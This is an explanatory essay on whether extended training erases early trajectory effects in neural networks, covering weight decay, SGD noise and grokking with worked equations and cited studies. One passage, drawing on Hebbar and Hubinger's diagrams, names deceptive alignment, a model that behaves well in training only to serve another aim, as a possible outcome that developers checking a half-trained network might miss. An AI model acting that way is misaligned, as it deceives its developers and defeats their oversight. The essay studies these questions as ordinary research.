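# Whether longer training erases the effects of a neural network's early training

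## The question, and what it means for an early effect to be erased

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights through a long series of small corrections, each meant to make the network fit its example data slightly better. Two training runs on the same data can end with different networks. The networks may have started from different random weights or learned the parts of the task in a different order, or someone may have briefly changed the training procedure near the beginning. A difference that arises in any of these ways is a trajectory effect. Researchers disagree about how many trajectory effects would survive longer training, and some arguments in AI safety about which goals an AI system will end up with assume one answer or the other.

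A simple demonstration appeared in the comments under a post by Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*. One reader offered to bet that most current kinds of network show basically no dependence on the path of training, since results in the field replicate so well. Another reader took the bet and linked to a website that trains a toy network, two layers deep and 500 neurons wide, and displays its decision boundary, the line at which the network's answer changes from one class to the other. Training with an L1 regularizer, a penalty that pulls every weight toward zero, gives a different boundary from plain training. When the reader left the regularizer on for about 100 steps and then switched it off, the network settled on a changed boundary and kept it for at least 5,000 steps.

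The reader with the toy network argued that a simple nudge could steer a run to a rare end state even if all but one in 10^15 random starts lead to the same one. Picking out an outcome that rare takes about 50 bits of selection (2^50 is roughly 10^15), and 100 steps with a regularizer may well supply them. The would-be bettor agreed, and objected only to calling the process path-dependent because a deliberate push can change the outcome, when almost all random starts end alike. Neither settled how long the changed boundary would have lasted.

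### How training moves the weights

The loss is a single number for how badly the network fits its examples. For a network that sorts images into classes it is usually the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the correct class, so a confident right answer costs almost nothing and a confident wrong one costs a great deal. Gradient descent lowers the loss step by step. At each step the computer works out the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

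$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$$

Here *w* stands for all the weights together, *L* for the loss, and η for the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset at every step would be slow, so in practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The gradient from a batch varies randomly around the gradient from the full dataset, and the resulting randomness in the steps is called training noise. An epoch is one pass through the dataset.

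Most recipes also include weight decay, which adds a penalty of (λ/2)‖*w*‖² to the loss, where ‖*w*‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The gradient of the penalty is λ*w*, so, as the textbook chapter *Weight Decay* works out, the step becomes

$$w \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)\,w - \eta \nabla L(w)$$

At each training step, weight decay multiplies every weight by (1 − ηλ) before the update from the data is applied, where η is the learning rate and λ is the decay coefficient. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, this removes one part in 20,000 per step. The shrinking continues even after the network has fitted its examples and the loss gradient is close to zero. From here on, "regularizer" means any pressure on the weights beyond fitting the data, whether someone adds it on purpose, like weight decay, or it comes from the training steps themselves, like some effects of training noise.

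One commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post objected that the mathematics of SGD has little bearing on large-scale practice. Large systems train with AdamW, which has weight decay built in, and the commenter thought weight decay strongly influences which solutions they reach. The toy network, by contrast, had no regularizer after its first 100 steps.

The question matters only because an enormous number of different weight settings fit the training data equally well. Together these settings are called the equal-loss set. Some of them compute exactly the same function. Reordering the 500 neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes, and the number of possible orders has more than 1,100 digits. Nor does doubling everything that feeds a ReLU neuron, a common type that outputs zero for any negative input, and halving everything it sends on. *The Butterfly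 Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) points to symmetries like these, and to connected regions of low loss, as reasons why so many settings do the same or nearly the same job. It also reports that changing one weight early in training was enough to send two otherwise identical runs to different settings with similar performance. Weight decay favours some rescaled versions of a network over others, because their weights differ in size, but it affects all reordered versions equally. Comparing two networks weight by weight is therefore the wrong test of whether an early difference has gone.

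Other members of the equal-loss set compute different functions. Hubinger (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the edited transcript of a talk, gives the example of a classifier trained on blue objects of one shape and red objects of another. A rule based on color and a rule based on shape both fit perfectly, and they give different answers only when the colors are swapped. Hubinger reports that this test always shows the network to have learned color. *QAPR 4: Inductive biases* (Quintin, 2022), a roundup of papers, defines inductive biases as the factors that incline a training process toward some of the models that fit and away from others. A regularizer is one such factor. It favors the member of the equal-loss set that scores best by its own measure, which for weight decay means the smallest weights.

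### High and low path dependence

Hebbar and Hubinger define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behavior to the details of its training. When path dependence is high, small changes to the training procedure can alter how the finished network handles unfamiliar inputs. Structures that form early persist, and predicting the result requires following the order in which the network learns things. When path dependence is low, similar setups lead to the same result regardless of the order of learning. Late training often replaces early structures, and a general rule such as "the simplest solution that fits" may be enough to predict the outcome. Hebbar and Hubinger do not firmly favor either case, and they say they have no proof that the properties of each case occur together.

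They suggest measuring separately how well a half-trained network predicts the finished one and how well the finished network from one run predicts the finished network from another. If training erases a trajectory effect, the half-trained network predicts its own finished state poorly, while the finished network from a separate run predicts it well.

The post illustrates the idea with diagrams of features that a network acquires during training. In the simplest, a network learns A and B in either order and ends up the same. In the diagram for high path dependence, A leads to C and B leads to D, and a network cannot have both C and D, so whichever of A and B comes first decides the end state. Hebbar and Hubinger add that there may be a route from one apparent end state to the other, but "training is stopped before it occurs". They liken such a route to grokking, a late jump from memorizing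 the training examples to a rule that works on new ones. Another diagram, which they classify as low path dependence, starts the same way, but after C or D forms, a feature E arises and destroys whichever one the network has.

The C-or-D diagram and the diagram with E could describe one network at two stopping points, with early history deciding the outcome only if training stops before E. If so, calling a training setup path-dependent requires saying how long the run is. In the post, C stands for corrigibility, a disposition to accept correction, and D stands for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training only because doing so serves some other aim. If the run ends before E, developers can learn what they will get by checking the half-trained network for D, but if it reaches E, having found C earlier gives them no assurance about the final network.

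In the replies, one reader doubted that a single answer could hold for all of machine learning, since path dependence probably varies between training processes, and suggested treating it as something developers can choose. The same reader pointed out that two runs that come out differently are enough to show path dependence, but showing its absence would require establishing that two networks are equivalent on basically all inputs. Another reader expected most of the path dependence that matters for safety to come from training in which a model's behavior affects the data it learns from next, as in reinforcement learning. An early quirk can then keep producing data that reinforces it. Most experiments on how long early differences last use fixed datasets, where this feedback can't occur.

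In his talk, Hubinger leans slightly toward low path dependence, largely because of grokking. A network training on an arithmetic task spends a very long time learning "a bunch of random stuff" and then converges on the exact algorithm. He argues that what happened in the long middle stretch made no difference, because the end point was overdetermined. He also cites Mingard and colleagues, who found that gradient descent is about as likely to reach a given network as random sampling from the starting distribution would be if only networks that perform well were kept. As evidence for the other side, he cites copies of BERT, a language model, that sometimes generalized in completely different ways after researchers fine-tuned them on exactly the same data. He also cites reinforcement learning, where repeated runs of one setup may succeed or fail outright.

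According to a footnote to the transcript, an audience member checked with a student who works on grokking and reported that the grokking example used weight decay and that grokking does not happen without it. Hubinger agreed that weight decay mostly drove the effect. He suggested that weight decay may enforce the architecture's built-in preference for simplicity, or that without it the gradient may be too small to change the network once it has fitted its examples. Either way, the two cases are compatible, because weight decay kept acting on the arithmetic network throughout the long middle stretch, while nothing acted on the toy network from the comments after step 100. Grokking is therefore good evidence that time together with weight decay can replace an early solution, but much weaker evidence about time alone.

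Weight decay does not guarantee that a network will switch to a better rule within a practical amount of training, even when such a rule exists. Quintin describes a dataset on which a simple feature classifies most examples correctly and a slightly more complex feature classifies all of them correctly. Networks learned the simple feature and memorized the exceptions. Quintin continued training with weight decay for 2.5 million steps and saw no grokking. This was one informal check, and a longer run or stronger weight decay might have ended differently.

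### What could become equal

One commenter on the 2022 post was willing to accept "low path-dependence for loss, moderate-to-high for specific representations and behaviours". Whether an early effect has been "erased" therefore depends on what is being compared. As two runs continue, at least four things could become equal: their loss, their behavior on the training distribution (new inputs of the same kind as the training data), their off-distribution behavior (what they do on inputs unlike the training data), and their internal algorithm. Two networks with the same algorithm will also match on the other three, while equal loss guarantees very little about the rest.

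*Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) gives a clear example of networks that have equal loss but behave differently. The study trained image classifiers for 200 epochs and varied when weight decay was on. Networks with weight decay for only the first 100 epochs misclassified about 5 percent of test images, as did networks with weight decay throughout. When weight decay began at epoch 50 and continued to the end, the error was about 7 percent. All of these networks could fit the training images completely, and the late starters finished under the same loss and penalty as the networks with weight decay throughout. This resembles the toy example with the effect reversed, since the lasting effect here comes from the early absence of a regularizer. The overall size of the weights changed after each switch but test accuracy did not, so movement of the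 weights does not by itself show that an early effect is fading.

Networks with equal accuracy can still differ internally. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small networks with identical starting weights on images of handwritten digits. One network in each pair learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other learned them in the reverse order. Both then trained on the same sequence of batches covering all ten digits, without weight decay. After 50,000 of these shared steps, their accuracies differed by an average of 0.18 percentage points across five pairs, but they still disagreed on 2.9 percent of the test images. Mutlu also measured the difference between the two networks' internal responses to the same images, where 0 means complete agreement. It rose from 0.15 at 10,000 steps to 0.19 at 50,000. With only five pairs,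 the rise may be due to chance, but the difference showed no sign of shrinking toward zero.

How much such an internal difference matters is less clear. Mutlu trained new, very simple classifiers on the internal activity of networks from the 10,000-step mark. With 500 labeled examples per digit, accuracy differed by no more than half a percentage point between the two training histories. Both kinds of network held nearly the same information about the digits but arranged it differently. A measure of internal difference is also only a proxy for the algorithm, because two networks can respond differently inside and still follow what a person would describe as the same procedure.

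Off-distribution behavior is the hardest of the four to check, and the safety arguments depend on it. In another footnote, Hubinger says his notion of path dependence assumes that the runs already agree on the training data, and concerns whether they share an algorithm and generalize in the same way. Training loss can't show whether they do. If every blue object in the training data has one shape and every red object the other, the color and shape rules agree on every example, however long training on that data continues. If more training does replace one rule with the other, the cause must be a regularizer or some other inductive bias.

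### In the limit and within a budget

The claim that longer training would erase an early effect can mean that the difference between two runs shrinks to nothing as the number of steps grows without bound, or that it becomes too small to detect within the number of steps someone plans to run. The forgetting time of an early difference is the amount of training after which nobody can measure it any longer. An effect with a finite forgetting time disappears in the limit, but it may still outlast every run that anyone carries out. When a difference persists throughout an experiment, the result gives only a lower bound on the forgetting time. That bound is 5,000 steps for the toy network's boundary and 50,000 for Mutlu's digit networks. Mutlu states explicitly that a difference that persists over the measured steps is not necessarily permanent.

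The number of steps or epochs can be a misleading measure of training length. In the main experiments by Golatkar and colleagues, the learning rate started at 0.1 and fell by 3 percent every epoch, so the first 50 of the 200 epochs contained about 78 percent of the summed learning rate. A network that received weight decay from epoch 50 onward had three quarters of its epochs left but less than a quarter of its capacity to change its weights. Running the same schedule for 10,000 epochs would have added almost nothing. The result is therefore weak evidence of what late weight decay would do if the weights could move without limit. The decaying rate does not fully explain the result, since a schedule that lowered the learning rate in a few large drops gave a similar pattern. A test with a constant learning rate was inconclusive because the networks did not converge. In *Do Deep Networks Forget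 Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) accordingly define a network's memory of its starting weights for a stated training length and recipe, and find that a network can fit its labels long before that memory fades.

In some setups, even unlimited training would not erase early effects. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) explains that ordinary batch training stays at any global minimum of the training loss it reaches, because both the gradient and the training noise are zero there. Two runs that reach different global minima will therefore remain different forever. A regularizer can change that. *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* (2019) describes image classifiers that first memorized random labels and then trained on the true ones. With plain SGD, they fitted the true labels perfectly but did poorly on test images. When the second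 stage included a regularizer or randomly altered copies of the images, they performed well on test images despite the same bad start. But a regularizer does not ensure that every run reaches the solution it favors. *Benignity of loss landscape with weight decay* (2025) shows that training with weight decay from small starting weights can still end in a spurious local minimum, a point where every small step makes the solution worse although better ones exist elsewhere.

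## What keeps moving a network after it has fitted its data

The weights of a network often keep moving long after it has fitted its examples. Theorists understand two of the causes fairly well, weight decay and training noise. The random pushes from noise can add up to a steady drift. Both causes act slowly compared with fitting. They move the weights along the equal-loss set, so the training loss hardly changes, and they can remove the effects of early training.

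### Weight decay in a model with three weights

Muşat (2025), in *The Geometry of Grokking*, illustrates the effect of weight decay with a model small enough to solve by hand. It has three weights and outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3$. It trains on a single example, the input (1, 1, 1) with the target 3. Up to a constant factor, the loss is

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}(w_1 + w_2 + w_3 - 3)^2$$

Any three weights that sum to 3 fit the example perfectly, so the equal-loss set is a plane. If the intended rule is "add the three inputs", only the weights (1, 1, 1) give the right answer on every input. These weights also have the smallest norm ‖*w*‖ on the plane, so weight decay favors them.

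Suppose a run starts at (2, 0, −2). The weights sum to 0, which is 3 too low. The gradient is the same for all three weights, so plain gradient descent raises each by the same amount and stops at (3, 1, −1). Let the training time *t* be the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. The error shrinks as exp(−3*t*) and falls to 1 percent of its initial size by *t* ≈ 1.5.

The differences between the weights never change. A second run that starts at (−2, 0, 2) stops at (−1, 1, 3). Both runs fit the example, but on the input (1, 0, 0) the first model outputs 3 and the second outputs −1, while the intended answer is 1. Without weight decay, their outputs on this input will stay different however long training continues.

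Now add weight decay with λ = 0.001. The loss still pushes all three weights equally, so weight decay alone acts on the differences between them, and it shrinks those differences as exp(−λ*t*). After the fit, the weights follow

$$w(t) \approx (1, 1, 1) + e^{-\lambda t}\,(2, 0, -2)$$

They pass (2, 1, 0) at *t* ≈ 690, and only 1 percent of the starting differences remains at *t* ≈ 4,600. With a learning rate of 0.1, the fit takes about 15 steps and the forgetting about 46,000. The second run approaches the same point from the other side, and the disagreement on (1, 0, 0) fades at the same rate. (Strictly, each weight ends at 3/(3 + λ), or about 0.9997, because weight decay also pulls the model very slightly off the plane.)

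Muşat trained the three-weight model from four different starts. Each run went to the plane first and then moved straight toward the point with the smallest norm. A two-weight version, trained only on 1 + 1 = 2, reached a low training loss after about 10 steps but needed a few hundred to add other pairs of numbers correctly. With a smaller λ, the model stayed closer to a perfect fit but took longer to generalize.

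### The general result, and its limits

The three-weight model is linear and its equal-loss set is flat. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) proves that the same two phases occur for a wide class of losses, including some whose equal-loss sets are curved. The proof applies to gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, in the limit of very small λ.

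In the fast phase, a run with weight decay follows almost exactly the path it would have taken without weight decay, and arrives near the point where the undecayed run would have stopped. The slow phase becomes visible at times of order 1/λ. Measured in the rescaled time τ = λ*t*, the weights then follow

$$\frac{dw}{d\tau} = -P_w\, w$$

where *P* projects onto the directions in which the loss stays flat. Weight decay pulls the weights straight toward zero, the loss cancels whatever part of that pull would spoil the fit, and the remaining part moves the weights along the equal-loss set in the direction that reduces their norm fastest. In the three-weight model, *P* subtracts the average from the three weights, which is why only the differences between them shrink.

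Very small weight decay is therefore not equivalent to none. If its strength λ goes to zero while the length of the run stays fixed, the network ends where the fast phase left it, but if training runs forever at each λ before λ is taken to zero, the network ends where the drift leads. Boursier and colleagues identify grokking with the cases in which these two end points differ.

Muşat gives a complementary argument for the case of squared error. Close to the equal-loss set, the gradient of the loss becomes perpendicular to the set, so it holds the weights near the set without moving them along it. To test how much norm reduction can do alone, Muşat simulated a two-layer network learning addition modulo 37. Muşat always set the second layer to its best value for the current first layer, which kept the training loss at exactly zero, and changed the first layer only to reduce the norm. Test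 accuracy was no better than guessing for the first 500 steps and reached 100 percent after about 2,000.

The theorem of Boursier and colleagues assumes that the loss is smooth and that the weights stay bounded in the undecayed run. It also assumes that the points where this run could stop form a smooth surface of local minima, and that the loss curves upward at no less than some fixed rate in every direction leading off the surface. Regression problems often meet these conditions, at least away from exceptional points, but classification problems do not when the network can separate the classes perfectly. The loss −log *p* then keeps falling as the weights grow, so the undecayed weights grow without bound and never reach a surface to drift along. The theorem also does not cover ReLU networks, because a ReLU has a kink at zero.

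Experiments suggest that the result holds somewhat more widely than has been proved. Boursier and colleagues trained a ReLU network of 100 neurons on 10 points from a simple target curve, with λ = 0.001. The training loss was nearly zero by *t* = 1, but the network followed the target poorly between the points. The norm began to fall at around *t* = 1/λ, and much later the network still fitted the points but followed the target far more closely. They saw the same order of events when they trained a model to fill in a 20-by-20 table from half of its entries. The model fitted the known entries by *t* ≈ 1 and recovered the whole table by *t* ≈ 10,000.

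A more important limit is that the drift is local. Boursier and colleagues prove that it leads toward points where no small move along the surface changes the norm to first order, and that if it approaches a strict local minimum of the norm, the run with small weight decay ends there. They do not prove that it finds the smallest norm overall, and in general it won't. The drift also stays on the connected piece of the surface that the fast phase reached. Longer training therefore erases the differences between two runs if they land in the same valley of the norm, but otherwise the differences can persist however long training continues.

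### How long the early solution lasts

The time scale 1/λ is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) gives explicit bounds for ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. When a linear model has more weights than examples, its starting weights split into two parts. One part affects the outputs on the training examples, and the loss corrects it quickly. The other part has no effect on those outputs, and each step only multiplies it by 1 − ηλ. This second part, which is (2, 0, −2) in the three-weight model, does affect the outputs on new inputs, so the test error stays high until it has faded.

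The resulting delay grows in proportion to 1/(ηλ). In the standard setting of their experiments, with 100 examples, 1,000 weights, a learning rate of 1 and λ = 0.0001, the bound of Xu and colleagues implies that the test error needs at least 12,000 steps to fall to 0.01. Halving λ doubles that number. Larger starting weights lengthen the delay much less, because their variance enters the bound only through its logarithm. With the earlier example's settings, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the hidden part of the start would need about 92,000 steps to shrink to 1 percent of its original size if the learning rate stayed constant.

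This proof is new because it covers the whole sequence, from the early fit through the long period of poor generalization to the eventual success. Boursier and colleagues had not shown that the first solution generalizes badly or that the last one generalizes well. The proof requires a linear model and a target that the model can represent exactly, and Xu and colleagues have no comparable proof for other targets. But in small ReLU networks trained to output zero everywhere, they found that the delay depended on λ and the other settings in a qualitatively similar way.

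Starting differences fade smoothly in the linear case, but in a nonlinear network the change can come suddenly, as Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) prove in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*. They consider networks whose starting weights are a fixed pattern multiplied by a large factor α. A tiny change to the pattern is then enough to fit the data, and weight decay shrinks the weights without changing their proportions, so for a long time they stay close to α exp(−λ*t*) times the original pattern. Throughout this period the network behaves as a kernel predictor, a linear model built on fixed features that the starting weights determine.

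At around *t* = (1/λ) log α, the factor α exp(−λ*t*) has fallen to about 1. Tiny changes to the pattern are no longer enough to fit the data, so the weights have to change their proportions. Lyu and colleagues prove that at any fixed fraction of this time the network still computes the kernel solution. Slightly after this time, its weights come close to a candidate solution of a different problem, which is to fit the data with the smallest norm in regression, and to get the largest margin for weights of a given size in classification. The margin is the amount by which the network clears the decision boundary on its hardest example. A candidate solution satisfies the first-order conditions for a best solution, which a merely local optimum also satisfies.

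This result covers classification of perfectly separable data, which Boursier and colleagues leave out, but it requires large starting weights, small weight decay and a homogeneous network. In a homogeneous network, scaling all the weights by some factor scales the output by a power of that factor.

Lyu and colleagues tested the theory on a 97-by-97 multiplication table with 5 percent of the entries visible. The model fitted the visible entries in about 10 steps. In theory, it should fill every missing entry with zero at that stage, and its error on those entries was large. The error fell sharply after roughly a million steps. With their settings (α = 10, λ = 0.0001, η = 0.1), the formula gives 230,000 steps, about a quarter of the observed number, but it becomes exact only as α grows without bound. They also prove that, for this kind of table, the drift eventually brings the model to a global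 minimum of the loss with weight decay.

Longer training can also replace a good early solution with a worse one. Lyu and colleagues built a classification problem on which the early kernel solution is right and the late, large-margin solution is wrong. The network first reached 100 percent accuracy on both the training and the test data, but with more training its test accuracy dropped to nearly 50 percent, which is chance level for two classes. They call this "misgrokking". Weight decay erased the early solution, just as it does in ordinary grokking.

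### What happens to individual neurons

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, track the reorganization of individual neurons. Their main example is a two-layer ReLU network with 200 neurons, large starting weights and only four training points. Each neuron has an incoming direction, set by the ratio of its input weight to its bias. The network had fitted the points by epoch 447, when these directions were still widely scattered. Until about epoch 16,000, weight decay mostly shrank the neurons. After that, their sizes barely changed, but their directions drew together into tight groups by epoch 80,000. Neurons that share a direction act as one, so the network was effectively much narrower, and its output had come close to the target curve.

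Weight decay keeps shrinking the weights, so the network never fits its targets exactly. The small remaining error produces a gradient that turns each active neuron toward one of a limited number of directions. As the neurons shrink, the same weight decay leaves a larger error, which strengthens the turning. Weight decay shrinks neurons directly but changes their direction only through this error.

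The analysis also identifies exactly what an undecayed run remembers. For each neuron, let *a* be its outgoing weight and *r* the length of its incoming weights. Under gradient flow, the pull of the data on *a*² − *r*² cancels completely, and weight decay gives

$$a(t)^2 - r(t)^2 = e^{-2\lambda t}\left(a(0)^2 - r(0)^2\right)$$

With λ = 0, this quantity keeps its starting value. That alone matters little, because rescaling a ReLU neuron in this way leaves the function unchanged. But a neuron that outputs zero on every training input receives no gradient from the data, so it keeps its starting direction. Weight decay shrinks it as exp(−2λ*t*), but without weight decay it also keeps its starting size. Such a neuron can still respond to inputs outside the range of the training data, so the random start can affect the network's behavior on those inputs without affecting the training loss.

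Xu and colleagues do not show that the groups settle on the directions in the target function, and for some other targets they found more groups than the target has directions. Their proofs cover two-layer networks and, for the late stages, assume that each neuron stays active on a fixed set of examples. They also observed that strong weight decay lined up weight vectors and improved accuracy on held-out combinations in a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, but they offer no theory for this result.

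### The hidden penalty in noisy steps

Stochastic gradient descent imposes a penalty that is not written into the loss function. In *Learning the identity*, Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026) explain this penalty in two parts, first through the size of the steps and then through their randomness.

Gradient descent takes finite steps, so it doesn't follow the smooth path of gradient flow exactly. Write *g* for the gradient and *H* for the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes from place to place. Following the flow for a time η leads to

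$$w - \eta g + \frac{\eta^2}{2} H g + \dots$$

while one step of gradient descent leads to $w - \eta g$. The step lacks the third term. A slightly different loss has a flow that matches the step better:

$$\tilde L(w) = L(w) + \frac{\eta}{4}\,\lVert \nabla L(w)\rVert^2$$

The gradient of the added term is (η/2)*Hg*. Following it downhill for a time η contributes −(η²/2)*Hg*, which cancels the unwanted term. Finite steps therefore closely approximate gradient flow with a small penalty where the loss is steep.

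With random batches of *B* examples, the same correction applies to the loss of each batch. Averaged over batches, the penalty becomes η/4 times the expected squared length of the batch gradient. That expectation equals the squared length of the average gradient plus the variance between batches, and the variance falls in proportion to 1/*B*. On the equal-loss set the average gradient is zero, so only the second part remains:

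$$S(w) = \frac{\eta}{4B}\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla \ell(w)\rVert^2$$

Here ℓ is the loss on a single example. Among weight settings with equal loss, noisy training favors those where the gradients of single examples are smallest.

If the network fits every example exactly, *S* is zero across the whole set and gives the network no direction to move in. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* describes this standstill in ordinary batch training. Noise can drive a lasting drift only if the examples keep pushing the weights in different directions, for instance because their labels contain random errors.

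### Sliding along a curve

Arditi and colleagues examined a simple task, learning to copy the input. In the one-dimensional version, the input *x* is a random number, the label is *x* plus a random error ε, and the model outputs *abx*. The trainable weights are *a* − 1 and *b* − 1, as in a residual network, where each layer adds a correction to its input. The best possible model has *ab* = 1, which describes a hyperbola with two separate branches, one with *a* and *b* both positive and one with both negative.

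On the curve, the model's remaining error on each example is just ε. The gradient of the single-example loss (*y* − *abx*)² is then −2ε*bx* with respect to *a* and −2ε*ax* with respect to *b*. If *x* and ε both have variance 1, the expected squared length is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\nabla \ell\rVert^2 = 4(a^2 + b^2) = 4\left(a^2 + \frac{1}{a^2}\right)$$

Its smallest value is 8, at *a* = 1 and *a* = −1. It is 17 at (2, ½), which fits equally well. As predicted, each run, with a learning rate of 0.01 and one example per step, quickly reached the curve and then moved along it to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), depending on where it had started.

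The update rule determines how fast the model forgets its starting imbalance, *a*² − *b*². A step on an example with error *r* multiplies this difference by exactly 1 − 4η²*r*²*x*², whereas gradient flow would leave it unchanged. On the curve, with one example per step and η = 0.01, each noisy step removes on average 1/2,500 of the difference, so about 1 percent remains after 11,500 steps. Averaging over larger batches slows this decay in proportion to the batch size. If the labels have no random errors, *r* goes to zero, the factor becomes 1, and the model keeps its starting imbalance.

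Weight decay removes a fraction ηλ of an unopposed difference per step, while noise removes a fraction proportional to η²/*B*. Cutting the learning rate η tenfold therefore slows forgetting from weight decay ten times and from noise a hundred times. Training schedules that lower the learning rate toward the end weaken both effects, especially that of noise.

The slide does not carry a run from one branch to the other, however long it continues. Weight decay has the same limitation, and here it can leave a run far from the best solution, which is (1, 1), where the trainable weights are both 0. At (−1, −1) they are both −2, and the sum of their squares is 8. But any small move along the negative branch away from (−1, −1) increases the norm, so a run with mild weight decay on that branch settles close to (−1, −1).

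### A sign that two million steps did not change

In the higher-dimensional version of the task, two square matrices replace *a* and *b*, and their product must be the identity matrix, which leaves every input unchanged. The equal-loss set again has two pieces, one where the first matrix's determinant is positive and one where it is negative. The determinant is negative when the matrix mirrors space and zero when it flattens space. A continuous path between the pieces would have to pass through a determinant of zero, but as the first matrix approaches that point, the second must grow without bound to keep their product equal to the identity.

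Arditi and colleagues trained such networks with 16-by-16 matrices for two million steps. Some networks with larger starting weights landed on the positive piece and others on the negative piece. Without weight decay, noise brought the matrices close to orthogonal ones, which rotate or mirror space without stretching it, but favored no particular one. With weight decay, the runs on the positive piece moved close to the identity. Runs on the negative piece were still on it when training ended. On that piece, weight decay favors a matrix that reverses one direction and leaves the others unchanged.

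The difference probably does not persist for lack of training time. At the strength used, weight decay shrinks a weight that nothing opposes by one part in 2,500 per step, or by a factor of about *e*⁸⁰⁰ over two million steps. Any difference that decay could remove would have vanished long before the end. This does not settle whether larger or noisier steps could carry a run across the gap by jumping over a barrier.

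The surviving difference between these networks is only in how they split the computation between layers. They compute nearly the same function, whichever piece they occupy, and also agree on inputs outside the training distribution. The experiment is evidence that a trace of early training can outlast both forces, but it doesn't show a lasting difference in behavior.

### Each regularizer has its own destination

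Weight decay and noise can push a network toward different end points. If the random errors in the labels are larger in some directions than in others, the noise penalty favors a first layer that stretches each direction by the fourth root of its error variance, which is ½ for a variance of 1/16. Weight decay favors a factor of 1 in every direction. Arditi and colleagues calculated the factors at which the two should balance, which always lie strictly between those two values, and their trained networks settled close to the predictions. Training the same network on the same data with different λ should therefore lead to different end points, and further training will not bring them together.

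The solution that long training favors depends on how the weights are parameterized, not just on the task and the data. Arditi and colleagues expressed each weight matrix as a product of two trainable matrices, which left the network able to compute exactly the same functions. Noise alone then drove the layers' corrections to almost zero, whereas in the ordinary version they stayed large. The same thing happened in small ReLU networks.

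The noise theory is less well established than the theory of weight decay. Arditi and colleagues do not prove that training converges to the points that minimize the penalty. When the inputs and the label errors varied most in directions at an angle to each other, the trained networks did not match the theory's prediction, and smaller learning rates did not fix the mismatch. Their experiments used fresh data at every step and a constant learning rate, without momentum or an adaptive optimizer such as AdamW.

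Without either force, the effects of initialization don't fade in these regression models. The three weights keep their initial differences, an inactive neuron keeps both its size and its direction, and the starting point can affect the network permanently. Classification is a partial exception because its loss never quite reaches zero. The remaining gradient keeps enlarging the weights, and in homogeneous networks this slowly favors a large margin even without weight decay. Lyu and colleagues found that a network learning modular addition without weight decay eventually generalized perfectly, but its test accuracy no longer jumped sharply.

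## Grokking: when late training replaces an early solution

Grokking, a network's late jump from memorization to a general rule, is the clearest known case of late training removing something learned early. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) reported the effect in small networks that filled in the missing entries of arithmetic tables.

### The original experiment

The best-known run in the original grokking paper used division modulo 97. This arithmetic has only the numbers 0 to 96, and multiples of 97 count as zero. For example, 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which counts as 1. The full table has 9,312 equations, and a Transformer with two layers and about 400,000 weights trained on half of them. The model received each number as an arbitrary symbol, so it could learn how the numbers relate only from the equations.

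The network answered almost all the training equations correctly in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the held-out half barely improved until about step 100,000 and approached 100% only after nearly a million steps. Its loss on the held-out equations rose from about step 100 to step 100,000, then began to fall. Anyone who stopped the run at step 50,000 would have had good reason to think the memorized solution was final.

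The delay shrank or disappeared with more training data, and it grew very fast near the smallest workable amount. When the network trained on 25 to 30 percent of a table of permutations of five objects, removing 1 percent of the data increased the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 percent. For some operations, the network did not generalize within the training budget even with 95 percent of the table.

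Power and colleagues also compared training methods. Weight decay helped most, more than halving the data needed compared with most of the alternatives, and added noise also helped. But they used no weight decay in the division run, which they included to show how late generalization can begin. The claim in the footnote to Hubinger's talk that grokking does not happen without weight decay is therefore wrong about this run, the most famous example of grokking.

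### What happens during the plateau

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network computes. They trained a one-layer Transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 percent of all pairs and strong weight decay. The trained network does the addition by rotation. It turns each number into an angle, combines the angles of *a* and *b*, and scores every possible answer *c* by

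$$\sum_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\right)$$

The right answer makes every angle zero, so each cosine is 1. A single frequency *k* would separate the answers poorly. With *k* = 14, an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998. The network in the main experiment used five frequencies, whose waves peak together only at the right answer.

After identifying the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues went back through the earlier stages of the same run. At each stage, they deleted these frequencies from the output and measured the loss on the training examples to see how well the network could do by memorization alone. They also kept only these frequencies to see how well the new method worked by itself.

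Until about epoch 1,400 the network memorized, and the five frequencies played no part. Over the next 8,000 epochs the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat, but deleting the frequencies did more and more damage. The network was changing how it produced answers it already got right. The test loss suddenly dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed what was left of the memorized solution.

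The visible jump comes at the end of a long replacement. During most of the middle stretch, which Hubinger thought made no difference to the outcome, the network was building the final algorithm. A flat test curve is therefore weak evidence that an early solution is stable. However, researchers need the finished network to define the measures. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers typically apply such measures to earlier stages in retrospect. Nanda and colleagues had no general way to predict when the jump would come.

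### Why weight decay favors the general rule

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) asked why the second solution replaces the first when both fit the training data. They treated the network as containing two circuits, or internal mechanisms that each produce an answer, one by memorizing and the other by applying the general rule.

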